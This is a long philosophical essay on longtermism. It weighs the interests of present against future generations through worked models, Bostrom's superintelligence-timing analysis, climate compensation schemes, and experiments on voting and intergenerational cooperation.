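The philosopher Isaiah Berlin brought Herzen's protest to English readers in his introduction to the first English translation of Herzen's book. Time's *The Lost Philosopher* quotes Berlin's view that Herzen saw abstractions such as Nationality, Humanity and Progress as modern versions of ancient religions that had demanded human sacrifice.

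Herzen's sceptic makes a logical point as well as a moral one, and a small model helps to separate them. Suppose every generation has 100 units, spends x on safety and lives on the rest. The chance that humanity survives until the next generation is 1 − e^(−x/10). If every generation spends the same amount, the expected number of generations, counting the present one, is e^(x/10). The total welfare of all of them, in expectation, is

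(100 − x)·e^(x/10).

| Each generation spends | Each generation keeps | Expected generations | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 7.4 | 591 |
| 90 | 10 | 8,103 | 81,031 |
| 100 | 0 | 22,026 | 0 |

A longtermist who wants the present generation to spend all its resources for the sake of a wonderful future must explain why later generations, facing the same dangers, should not do the same. If every generation gives up everything for the next, humanity lasts longest but nobody ever benefits. Popper made the same objection to the utopian's principle, which he said would sacrifice each future period to the one after it.

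But the total is highest when each generation spends 90 units and lives on 10. The logical argument therefore rules out total sacrifice by every generation but still permits a very harsh rule. The argument also fails if the danger can be ended for good, because one generation could then consistently give up everything so that all later ones could live on 100 units each.

The remaining protest is the moral one that nobody may use the living in this way. Popper states it as a rule that "no generation must be sacrificed for the sake of future generations", and he adds that the rule holds however much happiness is promised and however many generations would enjoy it. He thinks all generations have an equal right to consideration, though our immediate duties are to the present one and the next. A rule that holds whatever the gains is a constraint in the full sense, so this protest relies on the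 separation that van Hoek rejects.

### Wishes that are already about the future

Most people would be horrified to learn that humanity was about to end, even if they expected to live out their own lives. Scheffler, who defended personal prerogatives, has also written extensively about this reaction. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) uses "afterlife" to mean the lives of other people after one's own death. His main example is P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which the human race has become infertile. Scheffler conjectures that people in such a world would stop valuing much of what they now do. Blumenthal-Barby explains in *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* that this would include research in science, technology and medicine. A biologist who expects her work to lead to a cure in sixty years, for example, would lose much of her reason to do it.

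In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler looks for reasons to care about the future that people's existing values already give them. Meijers and Wolters (2020) describe four in their review of the book. Reasons of interest arise because, for example, a biologist's work, and so her life, is worth less to her if nobody comes after her. Reasons of love come from an attachment to humanity itself. Reasons of valuation arise because valuing something partly means wanting it to last, and songs, friendships and traditions would disappear with the people who keep them going. The fourth is a kind of reciprocity, in which future people need us to leave them a habitable world and we need them if our projects are to have a point.

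If he is right, a government that cut all long-run spending to please its citizens would frustrate some of what they care about most. Meijers and Wolters suggest going further than Scheffler. Justice may require a society to protect each person's capacity to live by her own idea of a good life. If that capacity depends on future generations existing and flourishing, we owe it to *each other* to look after them. The constraint that protects present people would then include a duty to care for the future.

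Yet present wishes and longtermist aims only overlap, and they can still differ. The biologist needs enough successors to finish her work and benefit from it, perhaps for a few centuries, but not for ten million. Scheffler thinks the wish to preserve what we value is conservative, in that it attaches to particular things that already exist. A person who wants her language and her town's festival to survive may be indifferent, or even hostile, to a galaxy full of digital minds. That future could score very highly in a longtermist calculation while containing nothing she hoped to pass on.

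How much people care is also disputed. Scheffler claims that the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival and that of the people we love. His evidence is that nobody treats it as a catastrophe that everyone now alive will soon be dead, while the infertile world seems catastrophic. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, answers that people in the novel lose the future and still face their own deaths. The combination seems catastrophic, but this does not show which loss is worse. The characters also have a selfish reason for alarm. They hoard goods because no younger people will be there to look after them in old age.

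Hiller illustrates the mistake with a traveller crossing a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. Having both fruits is worth 110 to her, having only one kind is worth 100, and having neither is worth 0, because she dies. If she loses the apples first, that lowers the value by 10, and losing the oranges then lowers it by 100, so the oranges seem ten times as valuable. Losing the oranges first would reverse the figures, so the value of having both fruits is not the sum of two separate values.

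This gives a precise sense in which present and future might be inseparable. If the worth of our lives depends on what comes after, nobody can value the present and the future separately and then add the two. That undermines the simple weighted sum, w·P + F, but not objectives and constraints in general. A society could have an objective U(P, F) in which each part affects how much the other is worth, and maximise it subject to a floor on P. The society that multiplied present welfare by future value had an objective of this kind.

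### Counting the same future twice

Because present people care about the future, a government adding up benefits can count the same benefit twice. Suppose a refuge would cost $1.5 billion and be worth $1 billion to future people. Citizens who know this would together pay $1 billion so that future people could have it. If the government adds the two figures, the refuge seems to be worth $2 billion, which is more than it costs. But the citizens would pay only because of what the refuge would do for future people, which the government has already counted.

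Shulman and Thornley's test avoids the mistake because it counts what citizens would pay for moral reasons and leaves out future people's own welfare. A longtermist calculation that counts only future people's welfare also avoids it. The mistake can arise when the two are combined.

Some of what present people gain from the future is a separate benefit. The biologist's life may go better because her work has a point, in addition to whatever her future patients gain. Greaves's review of Scheffler's 2018 book shows how hard it is to tell these benefits apart. If reasons of interest are about one's own good, they are independent of future people's welfare, but Greaves finds it "somewhat grotesque" to give them much weight when the happiness of quadrillions is at stake. If they are not, as Scheffler insists, then the future matters to our interests because we already care about it or because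 it matters in itself, and Greaves thinks that in either case these reasons add nothing new. In a count of benefits, the self-regarding benefit is therefore a real but comparatively small addition, and the rest has already been counted.

Counting concern for the future as part of present welfare can also destroy a floor. In the worked example, let present people value each unit of future value at a twentieth of a unit of their own consumption, so that

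P(x) = (100 − x) + 0.05·F(x).

At V = 1,000, the society can now spend about 70 units on safety and report that present welfare is still 80, although people have only 30 units to live on. At V = 1,000,000, it can spend all 100 units, leaving people nothing to live on, and report present welfare of almost 50,000. The floor then no longer limits spending on safety. A longtermist who wants a floor to protect people alive now should therefore define it by what they have in their own lives, and count their hopes for the future separately.

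### Changing what people want

Even a well-defined floor can move if it depends on people's wishes. Citizens who have always expected 80 units may come to accept 60, and the state can help to bring that about. Its problem is then to

maximise F(x), subject to P(x) ≥ m(e),

where e is the amount it spends on changing minds and m(e) is the least that citizens will accept afterwards. Suppose V is 1,000,000 and a campaign costing one unit would lower m from 80 to 60. The state could then spend 39 units on safety instead of 20, and future value would rise by about 115,000.

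Popper saw the same temptation in utopian planning. People never behave quite as a blueprint requires, he argued, so the planners stop trying to build a society that suits men and women and begin to "mould" them to suit the society (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If the state then asks the citizens whether they are satisfied, they may sincerely answer yes.

A promise to respect citizens' preferences therefore has to specify which preferences count. If the state counted only those people held before the campaign, it would disregard honest changes of mind, and surveys suggest that views about the future do shift when people hear arguments. If it counted whatever preferences people held afterwards, it would have no reason to persuade them honestly. A more plausible rule would count changed preferences only if the change came about legitimately.

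Popper argues that persuasion is legitimate when the person persuading is ready to be convinced as well as to convince. She may be quite sure that she is right, but she would rather fail to persuade someone by argument than succeed by force, threats or propaganda. The presence of arguments proves little, he points out, because propaganda often contains them too. Gentle methods do not guarantee legitimacy either, and nor do good intentions. Popper recalls that persecutors who sincerely wanted to save people's souls burned many of them alive.

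Citizens cannot see whether a minister is ready to be convinced, so they have to judge by what she does. If her department publishes low estimates of the risk along with high ones, pays for independent criticism and drops a programme after losing the argument for it, it is treating citizens as people who might be right. If it publishes only the most frightening figure, or requires schools to teach longtermism without the objections to it, it is manipulating them, even if every sentence it prints is true. This test is less helpful when a policy changes preferences as a side effect. People may come to like a refuge because it brought jobs to their town, without anyone having argued with them or deceived them. In such cases it matters more that they can still close the refuge.

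The same worry applies to people not yet born, because choices made now will help to shape their values. *Longtermism and the Ethics of Intergenerational Meddling*, an online essay, imagines that people in the nineteenth century had been able to make their views on gender and empire permanent. Its author argues that present people should act as gardeners rather than architects, preventing collapse and leaving their descendants free to choose.

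### Where the separation fails and where it is only dangerous

Three narrow positions are incoherent, but each can be fixed while keeping objectives and constraints distinct. A rule that every generation should give up everything for the next benefits no one, which can be fixed by leaving each generation something to live on. Valuing present and future lives separately and adding the results makes no sense if each depends on the other for its worth, but the objective can allow for that dependence. A limit set by citizens' wishes doesn't constrain the state if the state may produce those wishes by any means it likes, so the limit needs a condition on how the state may change people's minds.

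Van Hoek's claim that a state cannot have a goal distinct from those of its citizens does not show that separating the two is incoherent, because present welfare and long-run prospects can diverge. Careful accounting can avoid double counting. Goals that nobody can check can corrupt officials, and this danger is grave when those officials can silence their critics.

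## How far present and long-run interests conflict in practice

A longtermist government that spent its money on vaccines and safer laboratories might go for decades without having to choose between present and future people, in which case it would make little difference whether it treated present people's claims as a constraint or as part of its objective. The distinction would matter a great deal if benefiting people in the far future required half of what the world produces, or holding back a technology that could save people now alive.

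### How much the standard argument asks for

The usual case for longtermism relies on examples such as pandemic prevention and AI safety, where spending is still low and an extra dollar may do a lot of good. Greaves and Tarsney point out that these examples are compatible with a modest shift of resources, perhaps less than 2 per cent of world income. The examples also bear on few decisions. They matter to a donor choosing between AI safety and bednets, but not to a transport minister, who cannot give the railway budget to AI researchers, and they do not show that anyone should consider the far future in everyday choices. On the expansive view, far-future effects determine what people should do in almost every decision, and would still do so even if the world devoted more than half its income to improving the far future.

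To see what could justify so much spending, Greaves and Tarsney suppose that the world now spends 0.001 per cent of its income on existential risk. They assume logarithmic returns, which means that each doubling of spending buys the same improvement and halves the value of the next dollar. They treat consumption in the same way and share it equally. Let k be how many times more good the next dollar does now if it goes to reducing existential risk than if it goes to someone living on $500 a year. Giving everyone $500 a year would take about 4 per cent of world income, so the best share of income to spend on existential risk, s, satisfies

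s/(1 − s) = 0.00001k/0.04 = k/4,000.

Greaves and Tarsney work out the first and last rows of this table, and the same formula gives the others:

| Advantage of risk reduction (k) | Best share of world income | Left for each person per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 per cent | about $12,500 |
| 100 | 2.4 per cent | about $12,200 |
| 1,000 | 20 per cent | $10,000 |
| 4,000 | 50 per cent | $6,250 |
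| 10,000 | 71 per cent | about $3,570 |

They report that some longtermists put the ratio at 10 or less and others at 10,000 or more, so the same argument can support spending very little or a large share of world income. In Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate, AI safety saves 4,000 times as many lives per dollar as bednets. If bednets and cash do similar amounts of good, that implies spending half of world income on AI safety. Their equally cautious estimate for pandemic work is that it does slightly less good than bednets, which implies spending almost nothing on it.

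The logarithmic assumption also matters, and Greaves and Tarsney say the case for it is far from conclusive. If the world soon ran out of useful things to buy, spending would stay low even at a high ratio.

Even a large budget for protecting the future need not require a large sacrifice from people alive now. One of their scenarios does involve such a sacrifice. Most people work in asteroid defence, AI safety or counterterrorism, while a few others grow just enough rice and beans to keep them going. Hospitals get little money and the arts get none. In the other scenario, narrow safety work soon reaches its limits, and the best remaining ways to protect the future are good government and a free, prosperous and well-educated population. Present people would have chosen much of that anyway.

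Greaves and Tarsney find the bleak scenario somewhat less plausible because its demands would lead to burnout and backlash. People's resistance to the sacrifice is a reason to limit policy, but it does not show that their interests coincide with those of future people.

They give one example in which present and long-run interests seem to coincide. More than half of the world's countries have health systems below the minimum standard in international health regulations. Raising them to that standard would help governments detect new diseases early, and by most of the risk estimates they cite, this would save more lives per dollar than bednets, even counting only the effect on extinction risk. Patients who use those health systems would benefit too.

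Measures that obviously benefit people alive now usually attract money already, so a longtermist's extra dollar may achieve little there. If she looks for neglected work instead, she will tend to find the measures that present people had least reason to fund, such as the refuges Shulman and Thornley discuss.

### Cutting emissions without a sacrifice

The philosopher and former economist John Broome argues that climate policy does not require one generation to sacrifice for another. Broome and Foley (2016), in *A World Climate Bank*, explain the idea with two islands, which stand for present and future generations. Factories on Windward Island cover Leeward Island in smog. Both sides could gain if the Leeward Islanders paid for cleaner air, but the wind is too strong for them to send anything back. The Windward Islanders, however, regularly float gifts downwind. They can cut the smog a little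 and keep some of the gifts as compensation, and the Leeward Islanders may still be better off.

The present generation leaves its successors roads, cities and machines as well as a warmer climate. It can invest less in roads and more in wind farms while consuming as much as before.

Suppose the present generation produces 100 units. Each unit of conventional investment is worth 2 units to the next generation, which will lose 30 units to climate damage. Five units of green investment would prevent 25 units of that loss.

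| Policy | Present consumption | Conventional investment | Green investment | Net benefit to the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 80 | 20 | 0 | 40 − 30 = 10 |
| Cut emissions, with compensation | 81 | 14 | 5 | 28 − 5 = 23 |
| Cut emissions, with a sacrifice | 75 | 20 | 5 | 40 − 5 = 35 |

In the second row both generations gain. Economists call this a Pareto improvement, a change that makes some people better off and nobody worse off. It is possible because people who burn fuel ignore the harm to others, so they burn some fuel even when the harm exceeds the benefit.

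Even so, in the third row the next generation gains 12 units and the present one loses 6, so someone who wanted the largest total would choose that row. Broome and Foley accept that the best policy involves a sacrifice, and cite Stern's suggestion of perhaps 2 per cent of income. They recommend the second row because years of failed negotiations have convinced them that governments will not accept the third. The remaining conflict is small by the standards of Greaves and Tarsney's table.

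A carbon price might leave the current generation no worse off on average but still cost a coal miner her job, so individual households and companies would need separate compensation. Broome and Foley propose a World Climate Bank that would issue bonds to pay for renewable energy and to compensate people like her. The bonds would raise interest rates and discourage some conventional investment, so later generations would bear the cost.

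The obvious objection is that this pays the polluter. Broome (2012), in *The Public and Private Morality of Climate Change*, argues that rich people's emissions are an injustice to those they harm. He cites a rough estimate that one rich person's emissions in a year shorten other people's lives by a day or two in total. He thinks rich people must stop causing this harm, and that each could do so by offsetting their emissions for a few hundred dollars a year. If a man hurts someone every day until his victim pays him to stop, the payment leaves both better off, but he has still wronged her. Broome and Foley agree that emitters have no right to compensation, and want most of the gains to go to poor people and to those who have emitted little.

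Some of the money might have to go to people who deserve it even less. In a response also titled *A World Climate Bank*, Arrhenius considers "bribing" fossil-fuel industry leaders to give up their influence. He finds this repugnant but thinks it may be necessary to avoid a catastrophe.

The transfer could also fail. In the example, if the present generation took its compensation and the wind farms didn't work, the next generation would have a net benefit of 28 − 30 = −2, worse than under business as usual. A government would also be tempted to borrow now and leave the emission cuts to its successors. And a generation can't compensate itself by leaving less if it was never going to leave anything. Broome and Foley answer that most wealthy people do leave something, and that pensions offer another route. Young workers could pay today's pensioners more and collect more in old age from workers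 not yet born. But they grant that the possible gains depend on how much people can transfer back in this way. Ferret Mas argues in a thesis on the proposal that the bank has feasibility problems too, and that the present generation has no option without sacrifice.

Broome has since questioned the no-sacrifice conclusion for another reason. Climate policy changes who will be born, so it is unclear what it means to make everyone in later generations better off. In a lecture, *Climate Change, Efficiency and Future Generations*, he says the conclusion is "subject to doubt". In *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024* (2024), he describes a new notion of efficiency that rescues it, though with less practical significance. His doubt is about whether future individuals would benefit, but later generations could still live better lives than the people who would otherwise have existed.

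### When to launch superintelligence

A generation can compensate itself for cutting its emissions, but not for postponing a cure for ageing until after its own death. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has considered the timing of advanced AI in terms of both present and long-run interests.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom reasoned impersonally, counting everyone who might ever live. He concluded that lowering existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a ten-million-year delay in settling space. Each year's delay wastes energy that could have supported a vast number of lives, but galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would lose less than 1 per cent of the total.

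Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average and that a well-behaved superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years of life. If the only choice is between launching it now and never, and a launch kills everyone with probability x, launching raises life expectancy when

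(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when x is below about 97 per cent. The result depends on very long lives. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Waiting would be better than either option if researchers could make the system safer in the meantime. Suppose they cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 per cent a year. Existing people must then weigh a safer launch against the chance of dying first. The next table shows the best waiting times for them, taken from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The last column shows the best waiting times for humanity's survival under the same assumptions, plus a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year from other dangers until a successful launch ends them. It leaves out the small loss from delay itself.

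| Risk if launched now | Best wait for existing people | Best wait for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | none | 16 years |
| 20 per cent | 8 months | 29 years |
| 50 per cent | 9 years | 38 years |
| 80 per cent | 14 years | 42 years |

In the second row, a launch after eight months gives humanity about an 81 per cent chance of survival, and a launch after 29 years gives it 96 per cent. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, the longer wait saves about 15 trillion lives in expectation. But the average life expectancy of people now alive would fall from roughly 1,120 years to 690, and about half of them would die during the wait. If success added only 20 years of life, existing people would want to wait about 11 years, and the gap would be much smaller. The severity of the conflict depends on how much AI could improve medicine, which is as uncertain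 as the risk.

In Bostrom's model, discounting future years of life at 3 per cent lengthens the eight-month wait to 2.6 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, existing people should launch at once, but with a typical degree of risk aversion they should wait about a year. He expects safety research to go fastest just after a system is ready, when researchers can test it, so he often recommends moving quickly until then and pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. A longtermist would welcome that pause and want it to last longer.

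The interests of people alive now also differ. At a 20 per cent risk, someone with ten years to live does best if the launch is immediate, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait about four years. Bostrom adds that poor or miserable people have less to lose from a gamble. A government that gives extra weight to the worst off will therefore want an earlier launch.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier essay, found that risks of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish actors would accept even higher risks. Actors can therefore have a private incentive to launch early even if they do not doubt the danger.

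### Risking extinction for wealth

How much risk people should accept also depends on what they would gain. According to Bostrom's summary of *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones models a planner choosing how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value.

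An illustration with round numbers shows why. Suppose that AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, with a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, and that society can switch it off at any time and keep its gains. Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's, and compare two utility functions, u(c), which measure how good life is at each level:

6 + ln c and 7 − 1/c.

Both give life today a value of 6, and both value a small increase in today's consumption equally. But the first keeps rising as people get richer, while the second can never exceed 7. After T years, society has survived with probability e^(−0.01T) and its consumption has grown to e^(0.1T), so it chooses T to maximise

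e^(−0.01T) × u(e^(0.1T)).

| Utility function | Time running AI | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + ln c | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33 per cent |
| 7 − 1/c | 4.5 years | 1.6 times today's | 4 per cent |

People with the second function would accept at most a one-in-seven risk of extinction, even for unlimited wealth, because wealth could raise the value of their lives only from 6 to 7. They might accept a risk of up to 50 per cent for a technology that doubled their remaining years at the same standard of living, because it would double the total value of those years. Bostrom reports that Jones likewise finds that the tolerable risk is much higher when AI reduces mortality.

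Counting future generations does not by itself change the choice in this example, because they would enjoy the higher consumption too. The conflict comes from timing. If society could get the same growth from a safer system in 30 years, future people would lose almost nothing by waiting, but many people alive now would die before then.

### What existing people want from AI

These calculations measure how long and how well people would live. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that most people also want other things. He cares about future generations, for example, and Bostrom's analysis leaves out that preference. Bostrom discusses concern for others, but only for people already alive. He suggests that grandparents' wish to protect their grandchildren and grandchildren's wish to save their grandparents roughly cancel out.

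Haggstrom guesses that an ordinary person would think it mad even to ask whether they would accept a 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone in 2030 in return for a thousand years of life. He cites no survey, and answers might change if people thought about their own deaths or their parents' deaths. But if he is right, a long delay in developing AI would satisfy present people's wishes while frustrating their interests as Bostrom calculates them. Scheffler's work on how much people's projects depend on humanity's survival gives some reason to expect this.

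He also thinks that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. But a surgeon asks the patient first, and a failed operation does not kill the patient's children. The analogy would still be imperfect with majority consent, because a failed launch would also kill the minority who had not agreed to it.

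Bostrom says that his results do not support any particular policy, and he leaves the impersonal analysis for later work. He also lists ways a pause could do harm, such as driving research into secret military programmes. Haggstrom replies that Bostrom is still responsible for choosing which analysis to publish first. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* similarly predicts that people will quote the surgery metaphor in favour of acceleration and forget the qualifications. This is a fair worry about how others will use the paper, but it doesn't affect the calculation. Someone who wants to wait 29 years should still be able to explain the wait to the people who will die in the meantime.

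### Improving a future that survives

MacAskill's essay series *Better Futures* (2025) argues that longtermists have paid too little attention to how good the future will be if humanity survives. It treats the value of the future as the chance that humanity survives multiplied by how good the future would be if it does.

Suppose that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and that a surviving civilisation would on average achieve only 10 per cent of the best possible value. The expected value of the future is then 8 per cent of the best possible. Guaranteeing survival would raise this to 10 per cent, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent. One more percentage point of survival adds 0.1 points to the expected value, and one more point of quality adds 0.8 points, eight times as much.

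People alive now would value these two improvements very differently. If the extinction would happen in their lifetimes, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would save 80 million of their own lives in expectation, while a better civilisation in the year 5000 would save none. Under Shulman and Thornley's test, their own safety would justify a great deal of spending on the first improvement, but spending on the second would depend almost entirely on what they would pay for moral reasons.

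The difference is smaller for some projects. A dictatorship that used AI to make itself permanent would oppress people now alive before it oppressed anyone else, so they have strong reasons of their own to prevent it. Rules for sharing out distant galaxies, by contrast, would do almost nothing for them. People now alive could even oppose efforts to improve humanity's values, because many of them would not regard the new values as an improvement. A tax to support a religion or philosophy they reject would take their money and use it against their own convictions.

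Greaves and Tarsney doubt that anyone knows how to reliably shape values and institutions over the long run. People have been trying to change one another's values and institutions for thousands of years, in hundreds of competing directions. Unlike extinction, which is permanent, a moral or political reform has no clear mechanism to make it last. Any estimate of the benefits therefore relies on subjective probabilities on which reasonable people can differ widely. For now, this uncertainty limits how much present people can be asked to sacrifice, since it is hard to justify spending a large part of national income on projects that may have no lasting effect. If someone found a dependable way to shape the values of distant generations, present people would have much more to fear from longtermists who wanted to use it.

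### Where the sacrifice is large

The conflict is smallest when a disaster threatens people now alive, because measures that protect future people also protect them. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, their programme to prevent such disasters would be worth more to an average American than it cost. Climate policy might cost the present generation about 2 per cent of its income, or possibly nothing if it were compensated. Refuges would give present people little protection, but would cost each of them only $5 a year.

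A small average loss to people alive now can hide a much larger loss to some of them. Greaves and Tarsney think it very plausible that philanthropists should invest more of their money for the distant future, although governments might seize it or later trustees might misuse it. Today, $4,000 buys enough bednets to save a life. Invested at 5 per cent a year after inflation, it would grow to about $526,000 in a century, and waiting would save more lives if saving one then cost less than that. The donor would give up nothing extra by waiting, but the person the bednets would have saved today would die.

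The largest conflicts come from two possibilities that nobody can rule out. One is that reducing existential risk is thousands of times better than helping poor people now and stays worthwhile as spending grows. The best policy could then be to spend half or more of world income on it. The other is that superintelligence could greatly extend the lives of people now alive but would be much safer if they waited longer for it.

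In the 20 per cent case, existing people lose about 3.4 trillion expected years of life from the 29-year wait. If each of the 15 trillion future lives it saves lasts 70 years, the gain is about a quadrillion years, roughly 300 times as much. A longtermist who adds up welfare with equal weights would therefore wait. If she accepted a constraint against lowering present people's life expectancy, she would have to launch within months. If the constraint instead forbade risking present people's lives without their consent, and they refused, she could not launch at all.

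## How far voters protect the future, and what institutions can add

If a government may do only what present people accept, future people get only as much protection as present people are willing to give them. That might be very little, because future people cannot vote or return a favour. But voters do not always choose what benefits them most, and researchers have tested whether a majority will give up money for strangers who come later.

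### Voting on what to leave behind

In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) gave groups of five people a pool of 100 units. Each group was a "generation", and each member could take up to 20 units, which the researchers exchanged for real money. If a group took 50 units or fewer, the pool refilled for the next generation. If it took more, the pool did not refill and all later generations got nothing. Each generation had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, so a game lasted five generations on average.

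Ten units each was therefore a fair share, but nobody had a selfish reason to stop at ten. In most experiments on shared resources, people gain when others in their own group hold back, so even a selfish person would vote for a rule that restrained everyone. In this game only later groups gained from restraint, so a selfish person would vote to take everything.

When people chose individually, 68 per cent took ten units or fewer. Even so, only four of the 18 pools that reached a second generation were still full, and none was full by the fourth. Other groups voted, and each member received the median of the five proposals. All 20 of their pools stayed full for as long as the games lasted.

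A rough calculation shows why the vote made such a difference. Suppose that a restrained person takes exactly ten units and anyone else takes 20. Without a vote, one greedy person is enough to empty the pool, so it refills only if all five hold back:

0.68⁵ ≈ 15 per cent.

With a median vote, three restrained people are enough, and the same population would refill the pool about 81 per cent of the time. Voting also changed what people chose. When they knew the result would bind everyone, 88 per cent proposed ten units or fewer, which raises the chance of a refill to about 99 per cent. Some of them had probably been willing to make a sacrifice all along, but not if someone else would make it pointless.

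Balmford, Marino and Hauser ran a similar game with a limit of 40 units in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (2023). Groups refilled 16.7 per cent of pools without voting and 87.5 per cent with it. When players knew only that the limit was between 30 and 50, the figures were 23.1 and 84.6 per cent. To separate the two effects of voting, Balmford and colleagues simulated applying the median rule to the choices of people who had not voted. With a known limit, this raised the share of pools refilled from 19 to only 33 per cent, while real voters refilled 90 per cent. Most of the gain in their experiment came from people choosing differently, whereas in the rough calculation most of it comes from outvoting the greedy.

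The vote worked only if it bound everybody. In one version of the earlier game, three people followed the median of their own votes and the other two took as much as they liked. Hauser and colleagues simulated longer games from the players' choices and found that only 1.5 per cent of pools would survive 15 generations under this partial voting, compared with 84 per cent when the vote bound all five players. They compare partial voting to the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which bound only some countries. A country whose citizens vote for strict limits on dangerous research faces the same problem if its neighbours do not adopt similar limits.

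Support also fell as the sacrifice grew. A fair share was only six units when the limit was 30, and each ten-unit cut in the limit lowered the chance of refilling the pool by about 15 percentage points. Nobody could win a bonus of more than $1, so the money at stake was always small. Someone who gives up 50 cents for strangers may well pay $5 a year for refuges, but we can infer little from that about whether she would accept losing half her income.

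The players were Americans recruited online who had passed a test on the rules. About half of those who signed up failed this test, which real voters don't have to take. The players also knew what would happen if they took too much, could not borrow from later generations, and voted directly instead of electing politicians. Balmford and colleagues cite another experiment in which elected representatives made cooperation worse.

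Groff points out in a blog post that these experiments show elections help "relative to everyone deciding for themselves". A longtermist impatient with democracy has a different alternative in mind, such as a court or a government that would protect the future more than voters want, and nobody tested that. Comparisons between real governments give some support to democracy. Among 128 countries, Hauser and colleagues found that the more democratic ones had more sustainable energy policies, even after allowing for income, inequality and corruption. But countries also score higher on their index for secure and affordable energy, which present citizens want for themselves.

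### Which answer is the public's?

Researchers can ask people about the far future directly, but the answers depend heavily on the question. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a version of a thought experiment by Derek Parfit to 2,507 people from the British public, the American public and British students. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Nearly everyone ranks them in that order. The researchers then asked which difference was greater, between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dead or between 80 per cent dead and extinction. Anyone who chose the second judged extinction to be uniquely bad.

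Only 23 per cent did so when the researchers asked the question without comment. The share rose to 50 per cent when they asked people to consider the long-term consequences and pointed out that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future. It rose to 77 per cent when they told people that this future would be much better than the present.

The 77 per cent were answering a question about a world in which a wonderful future was guaranteed. Their answer shows what they would think if they believed that, and many of them may not, so a longtermist cannot safely count them as supporters. The 50 per cent figure is more useful because the prompt mostly reminded people of something true. But the reminder was one-sided, since it did not ask them to think about the grief of the survivors or what else a government could do with the money.

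None of the three figures measures what people would pay. Most participants thought that humanity should prevent its own extinction, including many who did not consider it uniquely bad. A person can strongly want to prevent it simply because eight billion people would die. And someone who does think extinction uniquely bad may still refuse to pay more tax because she doubts that the government can do anything about it.

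That kind of doubt seems to explain a good deal of voters' short-termism. John's *Empowering Future People by Empowering the Young?* describes a study in which Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews asked 1,213 Americans about a reform of Social Security, the state pension system, that would raise taxes and cut benefits for a period to avoid much larger tax rises and benefit cuts later. People who opposed the reform mostly doubted that it would work as promised or that later politicians would keep to it, and impatience was not a major reason. If voters' short-termism often reflects such doubt, a vote against long-term spending is weak evidence that they don't care about the future, and a more trustworthy government could win their support without changing their values.

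People's own spending can also be a misleading guide to the policies they support. John cites research on the "vote–buy gap", in which people vote to ban products they regularly buy, or to pay more tax for green energy they do not choose for their own homes. Shulman and Thornley's test of what citizens would pay relies partly on such private choices, so it may underestimate what the same people would support as a common policy. This fits the results of the pool game, in which people offered more when everyone else had to do the same.

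When the public's preference is used to limit a government, it is probably best understood as what people would say after hearing the arguments on several sides and learning the cost. This is hard to find out with a questionnaire, so a government would have to bring citizens together for long enough that they could change their minds in either direction.

### Young voters are not a substitute

Several writers have proposed giving young people more political power because they will live to see more of the future. MacAskill has suggested giving their votes more weight. This need not treat people unequally over their whole lives, because everyone would get the extra weight while young.

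But John finds no reliable evidence that the young care more about the long term. He cites five studies in which older people discounted future rewards more heavily, six in which they discounted them less, and three that found no relationship. Jacobs and Matthews found no effect of age on support for their pension reform. A study of 305 Swiss referendums found that voters favour their own age group, but most of the issues, such as schools and unemployment benefits, concerned who should get what now. A 20-year-old was 10 per cent more likely than an 80-year-old to vote for environmental protection.

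Even if young people voted with their whole lives in mind, it would not help the far future much. A woman who is 20 today may live until 2090. She has a stronger personal interest than her grandfather in preventing a pandemic in 2060, but neither has any personal interest in the year 3000.

### Assemblies, impact statements and a second chamber

In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, John and MacAskill propose a futures assembly of 50 to 250 citizens, picked by lot and paid about as much as members of parliament. They would serve for around two years, question experts and give the government non-binding advice on behalf of future generations. Since they would not have to win elections or raise money, they could consider problems beyond the next campaign.

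When John and MacAskill wrote, no country had such a body, but Ireland had set up an assembly of 100 people in 2016 to consider abortion, climate change and other subjects. Its work led to the referendum that removed the constitutional ban on abortion. Members who have spent months with experts no longer think like the people they were picked to represent. Their conclusions are evidence of what the public would think if it had studied the subject as they did, but the public may still disagree. Ireland dealt with this problem by giving voters the final decision.

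There is some reason to expect people to take the role of representing future generations seriously. In a Japanese survey that John cites, researchers asked parents to cast an extra vote on behalf of their children, and a sizeable minority chose a different party for that vote than for their own. But an assembly member asked to speak for people in the year 3000 could much more easily attribute her own opinions to them, because she doesn't know them as parents know their children.

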